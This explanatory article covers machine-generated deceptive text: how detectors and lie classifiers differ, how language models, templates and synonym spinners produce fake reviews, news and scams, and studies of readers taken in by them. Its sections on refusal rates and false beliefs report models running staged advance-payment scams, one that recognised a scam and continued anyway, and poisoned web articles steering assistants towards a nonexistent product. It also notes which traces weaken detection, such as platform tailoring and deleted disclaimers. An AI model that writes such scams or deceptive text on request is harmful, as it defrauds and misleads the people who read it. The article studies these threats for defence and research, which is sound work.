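# Machine-Generated Deceptive Text: How It Is Produced and How It Is Detected

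## Machine authorship, falsehood and deceit: three separate questions

Machine-generated deceptive text is writing that a computer program produces and a person uses to make readers believe something false. Common examples are fake reviews, false news stories, fraudulent messages and invented personal accounts. The programs are now mostly large language models, which write one word or piece of a word at a time. A text is deceptive when the person using it wants readers to believe something that person knows is false, about the world or about who wrote the text.

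Two kinds of software exist for judging such texts. A detector scores a text for the likelihood that a machine wrote it. A lie classifier sorts statements into truthful and deceptive from their wording. It is easy to mistake a result from one for a result from the other, and a single hotel review is enough to show the difference:

> We stayed two nights in March. Our room was quiet, the breakfast was generous and the pool stayed open until ten.

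There are three separate questions to ask about a text: whether a machine wrote it, whether any of it is untrue, and whether whoever posted it wanted to mislead. All eight combinations of answers can occur, so answering one question does not answer the other two.

| | A person chose the words | A machine chose the words |
|---|---|---|
| **True, no wish to mislead** | A guest describes her own stay | A guest writes a true review and has a model polish it |
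| **Untrue, no wish to mislead** | A guest mixes up two hotels and praises the wrong pool | A model expands a guest's notes and adds a rooftop bar that does not exist; the guest posts the result without noticing |
| **True, wish to mislead** | A guest who expects a refund from the owner praises the breakfast, which was good, and leaves out the bedbugs | The owner has a model describe the rooms accurately and posts the text under a made-up guest's name |
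| **Untrue, wish to mislead** | A person who never stayed there invents a review unaided | A seller of reviews has a model describe a stay that never took place |

A detector can at best separate the two columns. This matters because honest people use language models too. The travel site Tripadvisor (2025) flagged and removed 214,000 AI-generated reviews in 2024. Yet most AI-written reviews are not fake, according to Becky Foley, the company's head of trust and safety, in NBC DFW's *Here's how many fake reviews Tripadvisor found on its website in 2024*. She said ordinary travellers use the technology to polish their writing. The story includes no figure to support "most". Tripadvisor bans such reviews anyway because it does not want "a sea of sameness". It put the number of fake submissions that year at 2.7 million, so the 214,000 would make up only about 8% of the fakes even if all of them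 were fraudulent.

### Falsehood and deceit

Philosophers usually define a lie without requiring that it be false. On the traditional definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out, a person lies by telling someone else something she believes to be false, intending that the other person believe it. In the encyclopedia's example, from a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, although he believes the man is somewhere else. By chance the comrade is there, so the prisoner has lied even though his statement is true.

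A person can also deceive without lying. For example, a woman is asked whether she has seen her former boyfriend this week, and she replies that he has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she went out with him the night before. The guest in the table who wants a refund also misleads with a true statement, in that case about the breakfast.

*What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger, 2025) applies this distinction to written text. It defines a statement as deceptive when it misrepresents what its author believes, whether or not the statement is true. Someone who thinks the sun circles the earth, but writes the opposite to seem educated, is deceiving the reader with a true statement. Fact-checking therefore cannot settle whether a text is deceptive, though a false claim may be a good reason to look further.

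Whether machine-generated text is a lie depends on whose belief counts. Under the traditional definition the liar is a person, and the encyclopedia allows that a person can lie through a thing, as when someone types false answers into a cash machine. By the same reasoning, a seller who posts a generated account of a hotel stay is lying, unlike the guest who overlooked the rooftop bar. *MAiDE-up* (2024) reports that some researchers call a model's first-person account of a stay that nobody made "inherently deceptive". "Inherently false" is more exact, since a hotel could print the same text as a labelled sample without deceiving anyone.

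Tripadvisor and the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) both define fake reviews by deceit, whether or not a machine wrote them, but they draw the line in different places. Tripadvisor's definition covers anyone who knowingly submits biased or second-hand content to manipulate a property's reputation. The FTC's rule, in force since October 2024, covers reviews that misrepresent the reviewer's experience, or whether and how much the reviewer used the product, according to the agency's *2025 Fake Review Warning Template* (2025). FTC staff add that the section on false reviews does not cover a reviewer who merely claims to like a product she dislikes, because it concerns experience and not opinion. Ordinary consumers also cannot be liable under the rule for what their reviews say. A reviewer can therefore lie, in the philosophers' sense, without breaking it.

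### How a language model picks its words

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "the breakfast was" it might give "good" a probability of 0.6, "generous" 0.3 and "cold" 0.1 (a real model spreads its probabilities over many thousands of tokens). The program picks one token and adds it to the text, and the model then computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the review is finished.

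Sampling means picking at random in proportion to the probabilities. Over many runs, "good" would come up about six times in ten and "cold" about one time in ten. A setting called temperature changes how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens. The program raises each probability to the power 1/*T*, where *T* is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add to 1. At *T* = 0.5 the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02; at *T* = 2 they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. At a temperature of zero, the program takes the most probable token every time.

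No step here checks "generous" against the actual breakfast. If the sentence is true, it is because the guest's notes were accurate, because most hotel breakfasts are generous, or by luck.

Machine writing also has no single style for a detector to find. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) points out that even one model's output varies with the model's version, instructions and sampling settings, and with any later revision of the text. *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text* (Geng and Poibeau, 2025) reviews research that found small changes to those settings can severely reduce a detector's accuracy.

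### Whose ideas, whose wording

In August 2026 Pangram, a commercial detector, labelled a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed by the investor Stanley Druckenmiller 100% AI-generated. "Of course I used AI," Druckenmiller replied. Paul Gigot, who edits the paper's editorial pages, defended the piece by saying the argument was Druckenmiller's own. Gigot's claim and Pangram's label could both be true, because the label was about who wrote the words, not who came up with the argument.

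The case opens *IdeaLens*, in which Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026) built a detector that works from a document's ideas, meaning the claims and events its author decided to include and their order. They reduced about a million web documents to outlines and paraphrased the outlines to remove the original wording. They then trained a model to predict from the outline alone whether Pangram had classified the document as human-written or machine-written.

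In the test, models wrote documents from human plans of increasing detail. IdeaLens flagged 94.9% of the documents when the plan was only a topic and 6.8% when it was a full outline. Pangram 4 still flagged 92.4% of the documents that followed a full human outline. For the opposite case, 17 computer science graduate students and faculty wrote 50 stories from scratch, following outlines of model-generated stories. Pangram flagged 8% of these and IdeaLens flagged 68%.

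The experiments leave little doubt that an ordinary detector responds to wording. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Zhang et al., 2026) also concludes, from student writing, that detector scores pick up traces of a model in the wording but cannot show how much of the thinking or effort was the author's. The result on ideas is less firm. In a small sample, IdeaLens missed about a third of the stories with machine-generated ideas. Its training relied on Pangram's labels and assumed that each document's ideas and words came from the same source.

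A detector may flag the guest's review because she had it polished. Rajendhran and colleagues found that Pangram 4 flagged 54.6% of the human essays in one collection after a model had lightly corrected them, and 94.3% after a fuller rewrite that kept the content. Whether those flags are errors depends on what "machine-written" means.

### How much machine text is enough

There is no agreed definition of machine-generated text. One definition that Geng and Poibeau quote includes any text "produced, modified, or extended by a machine", which would cover a machine translation or a text in which a machine corrected one comma. They argue that in practice detectors target something much narrower, the text a model produces in reply to common and direct requests.

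Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, try to make the choice explicit. They begin with a record of where each token came from: a human, a machine, or a mixture of the two, such as a human phrase that a model corrected. For a whole document they then compute

*share of machine tokens = machine tokens ÷ all tokens*

and call the document machine-written if the share reaches a minimum, which they write as τ (tau). Suppose a review has 100 tokens, 40 of them from a machine. With τ at 0.5 the review counts as human. With τ at 0.1 it counts as machine-written, though not a word has changed. Tokens of mixed origin do not count towards the machine's share, so a review that a model only corrected can stay on the human side.

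Few researchers state the threshold τ they use. Dycke and colleagues found that every document in two widely used test collections is labelled as machine-generated, including some that contain no machine-generated tokens.

The whole-document share is one of seven definitions they describe. Two others label each sentence or divide the text into a fixed number of human and machine passages. Two more compare the text's phrases with a body of human writing, either general or by the same author. The last two depend on what a machine-written sentence contributes, or on what the writer asked the model to do. In the version of this last definition that they tested, sentences that came from a request to polish the language are acceptable and count as human. That definition suits the honest guest best, and probably comes closest to what most people object to in machine writing.

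To compare the definitions, the team logged every edit while 99 people wrote, sometimes alone and sometimes with a model's help. The 362 texts they kept averaged 51% machine-generated tokens and about 23 switches between human and machine passages, so they can't be neatly divided into a human half and a machine half.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

A detector gives each text a score, and someone has to decide how high the score must be for the text to count as machine-written. Suppose a detector scores ten reviews of known origin. The five that a machine wrote score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.35. The five that people wrote score 0.70, 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

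The threshold is the score above which the detector flags a text. Sensitivity is the share of machine-written texts that it flags. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags.

| Threshold | Machine texts flagged | Sensitivity | Human texts flagged | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 80% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
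| 0.33 | 5 of 5 | 100% | 2 of 5 | 40% |

Lowering the threshold catches more machine text but also flags more human writing by mistake. No threshold classifies all ten correctly, because the human and machine scores overlap. A better detector may reduce the overlap, but there is a limit. Schnell shows that if human and machine writing are equally common, the lowest possible average error is half the overlap between the two probability distributions, even when we know exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text.

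AUROC, which does not depend on a fixed threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen machine text scores above a randomly chosen human one. The ten reviews make 25 machine-human pairs, and the machine text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ordering would give 1.

A detector with a good AUROC can still classify texts badly if its threshold is poorly chosen. Dycke and colleagues ran ten detectors on their logged texts, counting a document as machine-written when at least half its tokens were. Log Rank, which scores a text by how highly a language model ranks each of its words, had an AUROC of 0.825, meaning it put the texts in roughly the right order. But at the threshold used, it flagged 98.6% of the documents that counted as human-written.

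The definition of machine authorship matters as much as the threshold. Pangram's false-positive rate was 33.5% when the team judged sentences by their share of machine tokens. It rose to 60.1% when they judged the same sentences by what the writer had asked the model to do, a definition that made polishing acceptable. Many of these false positives are sentences that a model did alter, and they count as errors because the second definition permits the alteration.

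According to Schnell, a report of "98% AI-generated" could mean several things: the probability that a machine wrote the text, the fraction of sentences that look machine-like, a rank within some reference collection, or a raw score on a scale that resembles a percentage. To read it as a probability, one must also know the base rate, which is how common machine-written texts are among those under examination.

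### Which check answers which question

To find out whether a machine wrote a text, investigators can run a detector on its wording, test for a watermark (a statistical pattern that some programs put into their word choices), or check any records its generator kept. A detector's score shows that a text resembles machine writing, but Schnell warns against treating it as proof of how a particular person worked. To establish that, Zhang et al. recommend looking at drafts, revision histories, any disclosed use of AI and the author's own explanation.

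Readers can tell whether the text is untrue only by comparing it with independent facts. They can check the pool's closing hours and whether the hotel has a booking for two nights in March, but it may be impossible to check whether the breakfast was generous.

Establishing whether someone wanted to mislead requires evidence of what they knew, who they really were and what they stood to gain. A lie classifier checks the wording for signs of that intent. Tripadvisor increasingly looks at how people post their reviews, including sudden spikes in submissions and attempts to hide an internet address. Its investigators also pose as brokers of fake reviews. Once a paid reviewer has posted for them, they use the data from that post to find the reviewer's earlier work.

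## How machines produce deceptive text

There are several ways to mass-produce deceptive text, such as fake hotel reviews, by machine, and each leaves different marks on the text. A careful reader could see the marks left by older methods. Recent methods leave mostly statistical marks, along with the occasional disclaimer or stray remark that nobody deleted.

### Templates and synonyms

A template is a fixed text with gaps, such as "We stayed ___ nights in ___, and the ___ was ___." A program fills the gaps from lists. Five numbers, twelve months, ten facilities and ten adjectives give 6,000 different reviews, all with the same sentence structure. One of these reviews may pass as genuine, but the repeated structure will make the deception obvious when twenty appear on the same page.

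A more elaborate program, SCIgen, assembles nonsense computer science papers from hand-written sentence patterns. Academics and journalists have submitted such papers to journals to show that nobody there was reading submissions. *Tortured phrases* (Cabanac, Labbé and Magazinov, 2021) reports that other people then used the same programs to gain publications and citations, and cites an estimate of about four such papers in every million. Both readers and software can easily spot these papers because their sentences are grammatical but meaningless.

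Spinning replaces words in an existing text with synonyms. Web spammers do this because search engines often penalise duplicate pages, as *A Survey on Adversarial Information Retrieval on the Web* (2019) explains. Plagiarists do it to evade software that detects copying by searching for identical passages.

Early spinners worked word by word, so they broke up expressions that have a fixed meaning. *Detection of tortured phrases in scientific literature* (2024) traces the odd wording in some scientific papers to these tools. Cabanac and colleagues collected examples in which "artificial intelligence" had become "counterfeit consciousness", "signal to noise" had become "flag to clamor", and an ant colony had become a "subterranean insect province". They searched the literature for 30 such phrases and found the most matching articles in the Elsevier journal *Microprocessors and Microsystems*.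 They could not establish which tools the papers' authors had used, but suspected automatic translation or a language model as well as rewriting software.

*Identifying Machine-Paraphrased Plagiarism* (2021) used the tool SpinnerChief to replace about 13% of the words in texts at one setting and 19% at another. When more words were replaced, classifiers that looked for signs of paraphrasing caught more of the texts, but software that looked for matching passages did worse.

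### Grover: false news from a headline

Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *Defending Against Neural Fake News*, built a language model called Grover to study what a propagandist could do with one. Language models could already write realistic text at the time, but users had little control over what came out. Grover offered control by treating a news article as five fields: the outlet's web domain, the date, the authors, the headline and the body. The model learns the joint probability

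*p*(domain, date, authors, headline, body)

and, given some of the fields, writes a missing one token by token. The domain steers the style and the headline steers the claim. In one of the paper's examples, a user supplies a domain, a date and an anti-vaccine headline. Grover writes the body, then invents an author, and finally replaces the headline with one that fits the new article better.

The team trained Grover on 120 gigabytes of articles that 5,000 news sites published from December 2016 to March 2019. The largest of its three versions had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The training did not distinguish true articles from false ones.

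The team then asked crowd workers to rate 100 articles of each of four kinds: human news, machine news, human propaganda and machine propaganda. Three people rated each article. Grover's ordinary news scored below human news, but when Grover rewrote articles from known propaganda sites, their average trustworthiness rating rose from 2.19 to 2.42 out of 3. Raters judged whether an article read as though it came from a trustworthy source, so this score measures style more than belief. Grover's versions were less consistent with their own headline, date and author, scoring 2.64 against 2.85 for the human originals.

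For the detection test, the researchers trained several detectors on 5,000 human-written and 5,000 machine-written articles, then had them label new articles as human- or machine-written. Guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the percentage each detector labelled correctly, by the number of parameters in the detector and in the version of Grover that wrote the machine-written articles.

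| Detector | Written by Grover 124M | Written by Grover 355M | Written by Grover 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grover 124M | 90.0 | 79.4 | 71.3 |
| Grover 355M | 98.7 | 91.0 | 79.5 |
| Grover 1.5B | 99.8 | 98.7 | 91.6 |
| GPT-2 355M | 88.0 | 77.2 | 70.1 |

Grover was the best detector of its own articles, with about 92% accuracy against the largest generator. The best of the other detectors reached 73% according to the paper's abstract, or 70.1% according to the detailed results. Detectors larger than the generator were almost always right, while accuracy fell to 80% or less for smaller ones.

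These figures are for a detector trained on thousands of articles from the same source. With only a few, accuracy stayed near 50%. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover to the training data raised accuracy to about 78%.

Grover's advantage probably comes from traces of the sampling. In training, the model only continues text that people wrote, but when it generates an article it continues its own output, so odd choices accumulate and the text drifts further from human writing as it gets longer. To limit the drift, the team dropped the least probable words at each step, which leaves a different trace. Suppose the program keeps only the words that make up the top 90% of the probability. If the model's probabilities are accurate, a person picks a word from the other 10% about one time in ten. The chance that a person writes 100 words without picking any of these is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about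 1 in 38,000, but the program never picks them. A detector can look for their absence, and a copy of the generator can best estimate which words they are. Detection was hardest with a moderate cut-off.

Zellers and colleagues concluded that developers should release strong generators because defenders need them. The evidence supports this for news articles from a known generator, but less clearly in other cases. *Detecting Cross-Modal Inconsistency to Defend Against Neural Fake News* (2020) reports that other researchers used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to write fake reviews, and that neither Grover nor GPT-2 could detect them accurately.

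The reviewer who summed up the assessments for the conference, in NeurIPS's *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (2019), warned that the paper on Grover risked conflating "fake text", which a machine wrote, with "fake news", which is untrue. The objection is right about the 92%, which covers only fake text. The paper concedes that its detectors mainly use patterns in the wording and do not weigh evidence.

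### Instructed models and what their users can vary

Grover needed its own training run and could write only news. With a current language model, the user describes the text in ordinary language and gets a review, an email or an article. Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) concluded, in the words of their title, that "large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations." *Beyond Speculation* (2025) lists other uses in disinformation, including translating text, polishing the work of people who write in a foreign language, and retelling one story in many forms.

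Macko (2026), in *Evaluation of Multilingual LLMs Personalized Text Generation Capabilities*, had 16 openly available models write 17,280 social media texts in ten languages. Half of the texts were meant to support one of six false stories, and half to oppose one. Every text was for a particular platform, and two thirds were also for a particular group of readers. Three detectors flagged an average of 77% of the texts as machine-written. The test included no comparable human posts, so it measures the detectors' sensitivity but not their false-positive rate.

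The claim itself made little difference to detection, with detectors flagging between 74% and 80% of the texts, depending on the story. Even when instructed to argue against a false story, the models agreed with it about as often as they disagreed. Macko suspects that the instructions described the stories in a way that favoured the stories.

The voice a text was written in made more difference to detection. Detectors caught 75% of posts written for X, the lowest rate for any platform, and 78% of those for Mastodon, probably because posts for X are shorter. Macko also excluded refusals and garbled texts and compared the rest by how well they suited their platform. Detectors caught 93% of the texts that showed no adaptation and 67% of the best adapted. Tailoring texts to a group of readers had a weaker effect. Detectors caught 80% of texts with no sign of tailoring and 72% of well-tailored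 ones. Other language models rated the adaptation to platforms and groups, so the ratings are approximate, but the drop for platforms is too large to be explained by rating errors.

Users can also spread a scam over several messages, with the model answering each doubt as it comes up. *I Do Intend to Deliver* (2026) tested this with ten models, each playing a seller in 120 staged marketplace conversations and trying to collect advance payment for goods that would never arrive. In the 1,004 conversations where the model complied, the buyer paid 73% of the time, typically by the third turn. Messages in such exchanges can be too short for a detector to judge reliably. Cabanac and colleagues note that one detector for GPT-2 output came with a warning that its scores only started to become reliable after around 50 tokens.

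### Four ways falsehood gets in

In the simplest case, a person instructs a model to write deceptive text. The instruction contains the false claim, and the model supplies the rest, including quotations, background and a suitable tone. A fact-checker can concentrate on the claim, which stays the same however often the wording changes.

A model can also produce false text without being asked to lie, because it has no experience to report. If someone requests a guest's review of a hotel, the model writes what guests usually write. The review is inherently false because the guest and the stay are invented, but its checkable details, such as the pool's closing time, may all be correct.

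Sometimes a model gets something wrong and a person publishes it. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation, even about claims the charity had already publicly checked. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports better results from a test by NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard. Popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and did better than search engines at not passing them on uncritically. The AI summaries that appear above search results did worse. Errors are common enough to matter, but how common depends on the claim and the product.

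People can also cause these errors on purpose. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation into paid services that published many web articles promoting a smart wristband that does not exist. Several AI assistants later recommended the wristband as a top choice. A blogger who repeated that advice in good faith would be spreading a planted falsehood.

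The team reproduced the effect in a simulation. A few programs, called fabricators, argued for invented claims in messages and articles. Other programs, the readers, had no instruction to favour the claims. They read this material, searched a simulated web and could publish articles of their own. In the worst case, 96% of the readers accepted the claims. Acceptance barely fell after the fabricators stopped, because their articles and the readers' stored notes remained. In the basic set-up, a reader that accepted a claim always published an article supporting it, but acceptance stayed high even when the readers published nothing.

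Finally, a model can alter a true text while rewriting it. Mukherjee (2024), in *Safeguarding Marketing Research*, had a model turn genuine customer reviews into misleading ones, for instance by adding a complaint about the price to a review that had none. A rewritten restaurant review might question the value of the meal, and a furniture review the item's durability. Most of the detail in such a review can still be real, which makes it harder to detect than one that is entirely invented. Because genuine reviews seldom discuss price, even a few false complaints about it can distort the overall impression the reviews give. Rewriting can shift opinions as well as facts. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) studies this problem using models that edited or drafted people's posts on disputed topics.

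Errors and bad rewrites can happen without any wish to deceive, as when the guest's model added a rooftop bar. The text alone may not show which of the four ways produced a false sentence.

### How often models refuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests. Three studies from 2026 measured how often models refuse requests for deceptive text.

| Study | Request | Share refused |
|---|---|---|
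| *I Do Intend to Deliver* | Run an advance-payment scam (ten models) | 100% for Grok, 0% to 8% for the other nine |
| Macko | Write posts for or against a false story (16 models) | 0% to 32%, depending on the model |
| Khan and colleagues | Write a false news article in English (Llama 3.3 70B) | 17% to 37%, depending on the country in the claim |

The scam figures do not count warnings. Muse never refused outright, but 55 of its 120 conversations ended in a warning instead of a scam. In 133 of the 737 conversations where the buyer paid, the model had recognised the scam but continued.

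In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, Khan, Dogan and colleagues (2026) took claims that fact-checkers had found false and asked language models for news articles about them in eight languages, also swapping in names from 195 countries. In English, Llama refused about 34% of the requests about the United States and 17% of those about Eswatini. It refused 59% of requests targeting public figures but only 13% of those targeting religious groups. On the original claims, Llama wrote the article more than 97% of the time in Nepali, whatever the region. GPT-4o's compliance rate in Urdu was often 100%. Both models date from 2024, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products, and the variation across languages and targets is the more useful finding.

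A refusal rate depends on the requests as much as on the model. Macko found refusal messages in only about 1% of the output of Llama 3.3 70B, which refused a third of the English requests about the United States. Half of Macko's requests were for text against the false story, and nine of the ten languages were not English, which probably explains much of the gap. Refusal rates also differ between versions of a model. The older Llama 3.1 70B refused 32% of Macko's requests.

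Chatbots do not always refuse requests that have a clear bad purpose. In September 2025, Reuters reporters asked six chatbots for fraudulent emails aimed at older people (*We set out to craft a phishing scam*). Grok wrote one and added a warning not to use it. The other five mostly refused when the request made the intent plain. Fourteen months later, Grok was the only model to refuse every marketplace scam. Chatbots also still write false news when asked. Sood's *AI chatbots will happily create fake news articles* (2026) reports an investigation in which ChatGPT was the easiest to manipulate.

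Developers' own tests show uneven progress. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. It also found that Claude Opus 5 had fewer failures on election integrity than its predecessor. In both cases, the safety instructions Anthropic adds on its own website improved the results, so people who use the same models elsewhere may see fewer refusals.

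Safeguards separate from the model are only partly effective. In Khan and colleagues' test, Llama Guard 3, a program that screens requests before a model sees them, marked 43% of the English requests as unsafe but only 9% of those in Igbo. Having the system search for supporting evidence first reduced false articles by up to 53%, but it also blocked many true ones because the search often failed to find evidence for them.

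### What automation changes

The cost of starting to produce deceptive text has fallen sharply. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues spent about $10,000 on gathering data and $25,000 on training the largest Grover model. Someone who uses an existing model pays neither cost, because the developer has already paid to train it.

Producing deceptive text in large volumes is no longer very difficult. Khan and colleagues used four graphics cards to run Llama on 669,280 requests for false articles, about three times the number of AI-generated reviews that Tripadvisor removed in 2024. They left GPT-4o, a commercial model, out of this larger run because it would have cost too much.

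A single model can also write in many languages, though not equally well. In Macko's test, noise, meaning irrelevant or garbled material, appeared in 2% of the English texts, 19% of the German texts, and 30% to 34% of the texts in each of the other eight languages. About a quarter of the Slovak texts did not fully match the requested language. Most of this came from smaller or older models. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B almost always wrote in the right language and left noise in only 5% or 6% of their texts. Clumsy Slovak therefore suggests a weak model or a careless operator, but fluency is not evidence that a human wrote the text.

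Personalising a text used to require someone to write a new version for each audience. Macko's program combined stories, groups, platforms, languages and points of view in 1,080 ways, and every model responded to all of the resulting prompts. However, the models often failed to tailor the text as requested. Among the texts for a specified group, 47% showed some adaptation to the platform and 37% to the group. The two Gemma 3 models did much better than the average in all ten languages.

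### Which traces to expect

Some of the strongest evidence that a machine wrote a text is left in it by accident. In Macko's study, up to 47% of a model's texts contained a disclaimer, and some contained a refusal from the model. An operator who posts thousands of texts without reading them will publish these passages too, but anyone who reads the texts first can delete them.

| Method | Trace to expect | When the trace is weak |
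|---|---|---|
| Template | The same skeleton with different names and numbers | The reader sees only one text |
| Sentence patterns, as in SCIgen | Correct grammar, no meaning | Nobody reads closely |
| Synonym replacement | Strange substitutes for fixed expressions | The tool changes few words or keeps set phrases whole |
| Generation from a headline and outlet, as in Grover | Missing rare words, or a drift away from human wording; a body that strays from its headline | The detector is smaller than the generator or has seen few of its texts |
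| Instructed model, unedited | Disclaimers, refusal messages, noise, the wrong language | The model is strong, or someone tidies the text |
| Instructed model, tailored to a platform or group | Fewer machine-like patterns in the wording | The post is short and suits its platform |
| Model in a conversation | Little in any one message; a quick move towards payment | The investigator has only part of the exchange |
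| Invented personal account | Plausible, common details and no record of the event | No outside record exists to check |
| True text altered by a model | Real details around a changed judgement | The original is not available for comparison |

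## How well readers are deceived

Experiments on readers measure whether people recognise machine writing, whether a text changes their beliefs, and whether they comply with its requests, such as to click a link. These are separate outcomes because readers can mistake a machine's text for a person's without believing its claims, and can be persuaded by a text they know a machine wrote.

### Fake reviews

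Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested only whether readers could recognise fake reviews. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more in the style of real ones. Then 288 British adults read all 50, one at a time, and labelled each as real or fake.

Participants were right 50.8% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. They accepted 65.8% of the human reviews and 64.2% of the machine-generated ones as real. Their average confidence was 67, well above their accuracy, and the more confident participants did no better than the rest. Familiarity with language models did not help either. Younger people were slightly more accurate.

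People were more suspicious of positive reviews, so they were especially likely to accept fake negative ones. This could help a seller who wants to damage a competitor.

Seven language models judged the same reviews, and their accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. Grok-3 called every review real. Overall, the models caught 9% of the fakes, while people caught 36%. The models were general chatbots that had not been specifically trained to detect fake reviews.

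In this experiment, "fake" meant machine-written. The researchers counted the Amazon reviews as real, although a paid reviewer could have written some of them. They also did not ask whether anyone would have bought the products, so the result is about recognition, not influence on shoppers.

### Fraudulent emails

Phishing emails are meant to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. In spear phishing, the sender tailors the email to the recipient. Field trials usually count clicks, so they measure whether recipients comply, regardless of who they think wrote the email.

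Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, and told them to expect targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants at random into four groups:

| Email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
| Ordinary spam, slightly adapted | 12% |
| One email by human experts for the whole group | 54% |
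| Individual emails by a program that researched each person online | 54% |
| The same program, with a person correcting its work | 56% |

Each group had only about 25 people, so one extra click changes a rate by about four percentage points. The trial gives good evidence that a relevant email gets more clicks than ordinary spam, but it is too small to show that the program matched the experts. The experts also had to write one email to suit their whole group. A journal article, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), reports the same click rates from the same trial, so it is not a replication.

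In a later, much larger trial, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) sent emails to 7,741 employees of a German university as part of its security training (*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*). For the personalised emails, a program searched the web for each address, and freely available language models turned the results into a profile and then a message. A phishing researcher also personalised 100 emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each.

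| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, by a model | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by models | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by a person | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The paper gives 10.0% for the models' personalised emails because it divides the clicks by the number of emails sent. The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them. The difference came from personal details, which the human researcher used much better than the models did. But the researcher spent almost 12 hours on the 100 emails, while the models' emails cost about three cents each.

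Czybik and colleagues conclude that personalisation by a model almost triples the click rate, which is probably an overestimate. Everyone who received a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who received a generic one had none. Among staff with public information, the click rate for generic emails averaged about 6%, ranging from 3.3% to 7.6% across subgroups. Compared with that rate, personalisation less than doubled clicks. This estimate is also rough, because each subgroup had only about 100 people.

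Staff with the most publicly available information about them clicked least often on the models' personalised emails. The models did not use the extra information to write more specific messages, and people with a large public profile may be more wary. The university had warned all staff about the training beforehand, which probably reduced clicks, but it also let the emails through its spam filter, which a real attacker could not count on.

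### Romance scams

In a romance-baiting scam, the scammer spends weeks building a friendship or romance by text message, then steers the victim towards a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 insiders from such operations in Southeast Asia, most of them low-level workers who had survived trafficking. All 34 people they interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT in their daily work, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. Nobody described a scam that ran without people. The operations still used people partly because trafficked labour was cheaper than automation.

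The researchers then tested whether a model could build the same trust. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners. They believed both were people, but one was a program built on language models. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The program succeeded with 46% of the volunteers (about ten people) and the human partners with 18% (about four). Volunteers also reported trusting the program more and sent it most of their messages.

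This is reasonable evidence that a model can keep up a false identity for a week, but weaker evidence that models outperform real scammers. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training. They recommended a puzzle app, while the model recommended a productivity app, which some volunteers may have preferred. Installing an app is a much smaller step than sending money. The researchers also required volunteers to chat every day, whereas a real target can stop replying.

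When the researchers revealed that one partner had been a machine, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which one. Gressel and colleagues attribute this mainly to hindsight. Choosing the more machine-like of two partners is also easier than suspecting one without prompting. Some volunteers had doubts during the week, but nearly all of them decided that their partner was human.

### Propaganda and political argument

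In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) took six articles from covert campaigns that originated in Iran or Russia and had GPT-3, a 2020 model, write three articles on each topic. To measure belief, they asked 8,221 American adults in December 2021 how much they agreed with the articles' main claims. Each person answered about four topics without reading anything and about the other two after reading an article.

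Without reading an article, 24.4% of people agreed with the claim, compared with 47.4% after reading the original propaganda and 43.5% after reading GPT-3's version. Two of GPT-3's 18 articles failed to make the intended claim. Without those two, agreement rose to 45.6%, which was statistically indistinguishable from the result for the originals. The paper also reports 52.7% agreement for the best machine article on each topic, after a person had improved the instructions. That number deserves less weight because the researchers chose the best articles using results from the same survey.

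The articles could change people's answers even though only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy. The survey measured agreement right after reading, so it does not show how long the effect lasted.

DC Weekly, a propaganda site with links to Russia that posed as an American news outlet, copied its articles from elsewhere until September 2023, when it began using an OpenAI model to rewrite them. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, showed 880 Americans articles about the war in Ukraine from before and after the change. Readers found the site equally credible in both periods, and the articles' persuasiveness did not differ significantly. The site's daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site also changed some of its sources at the same time, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the rewriting.

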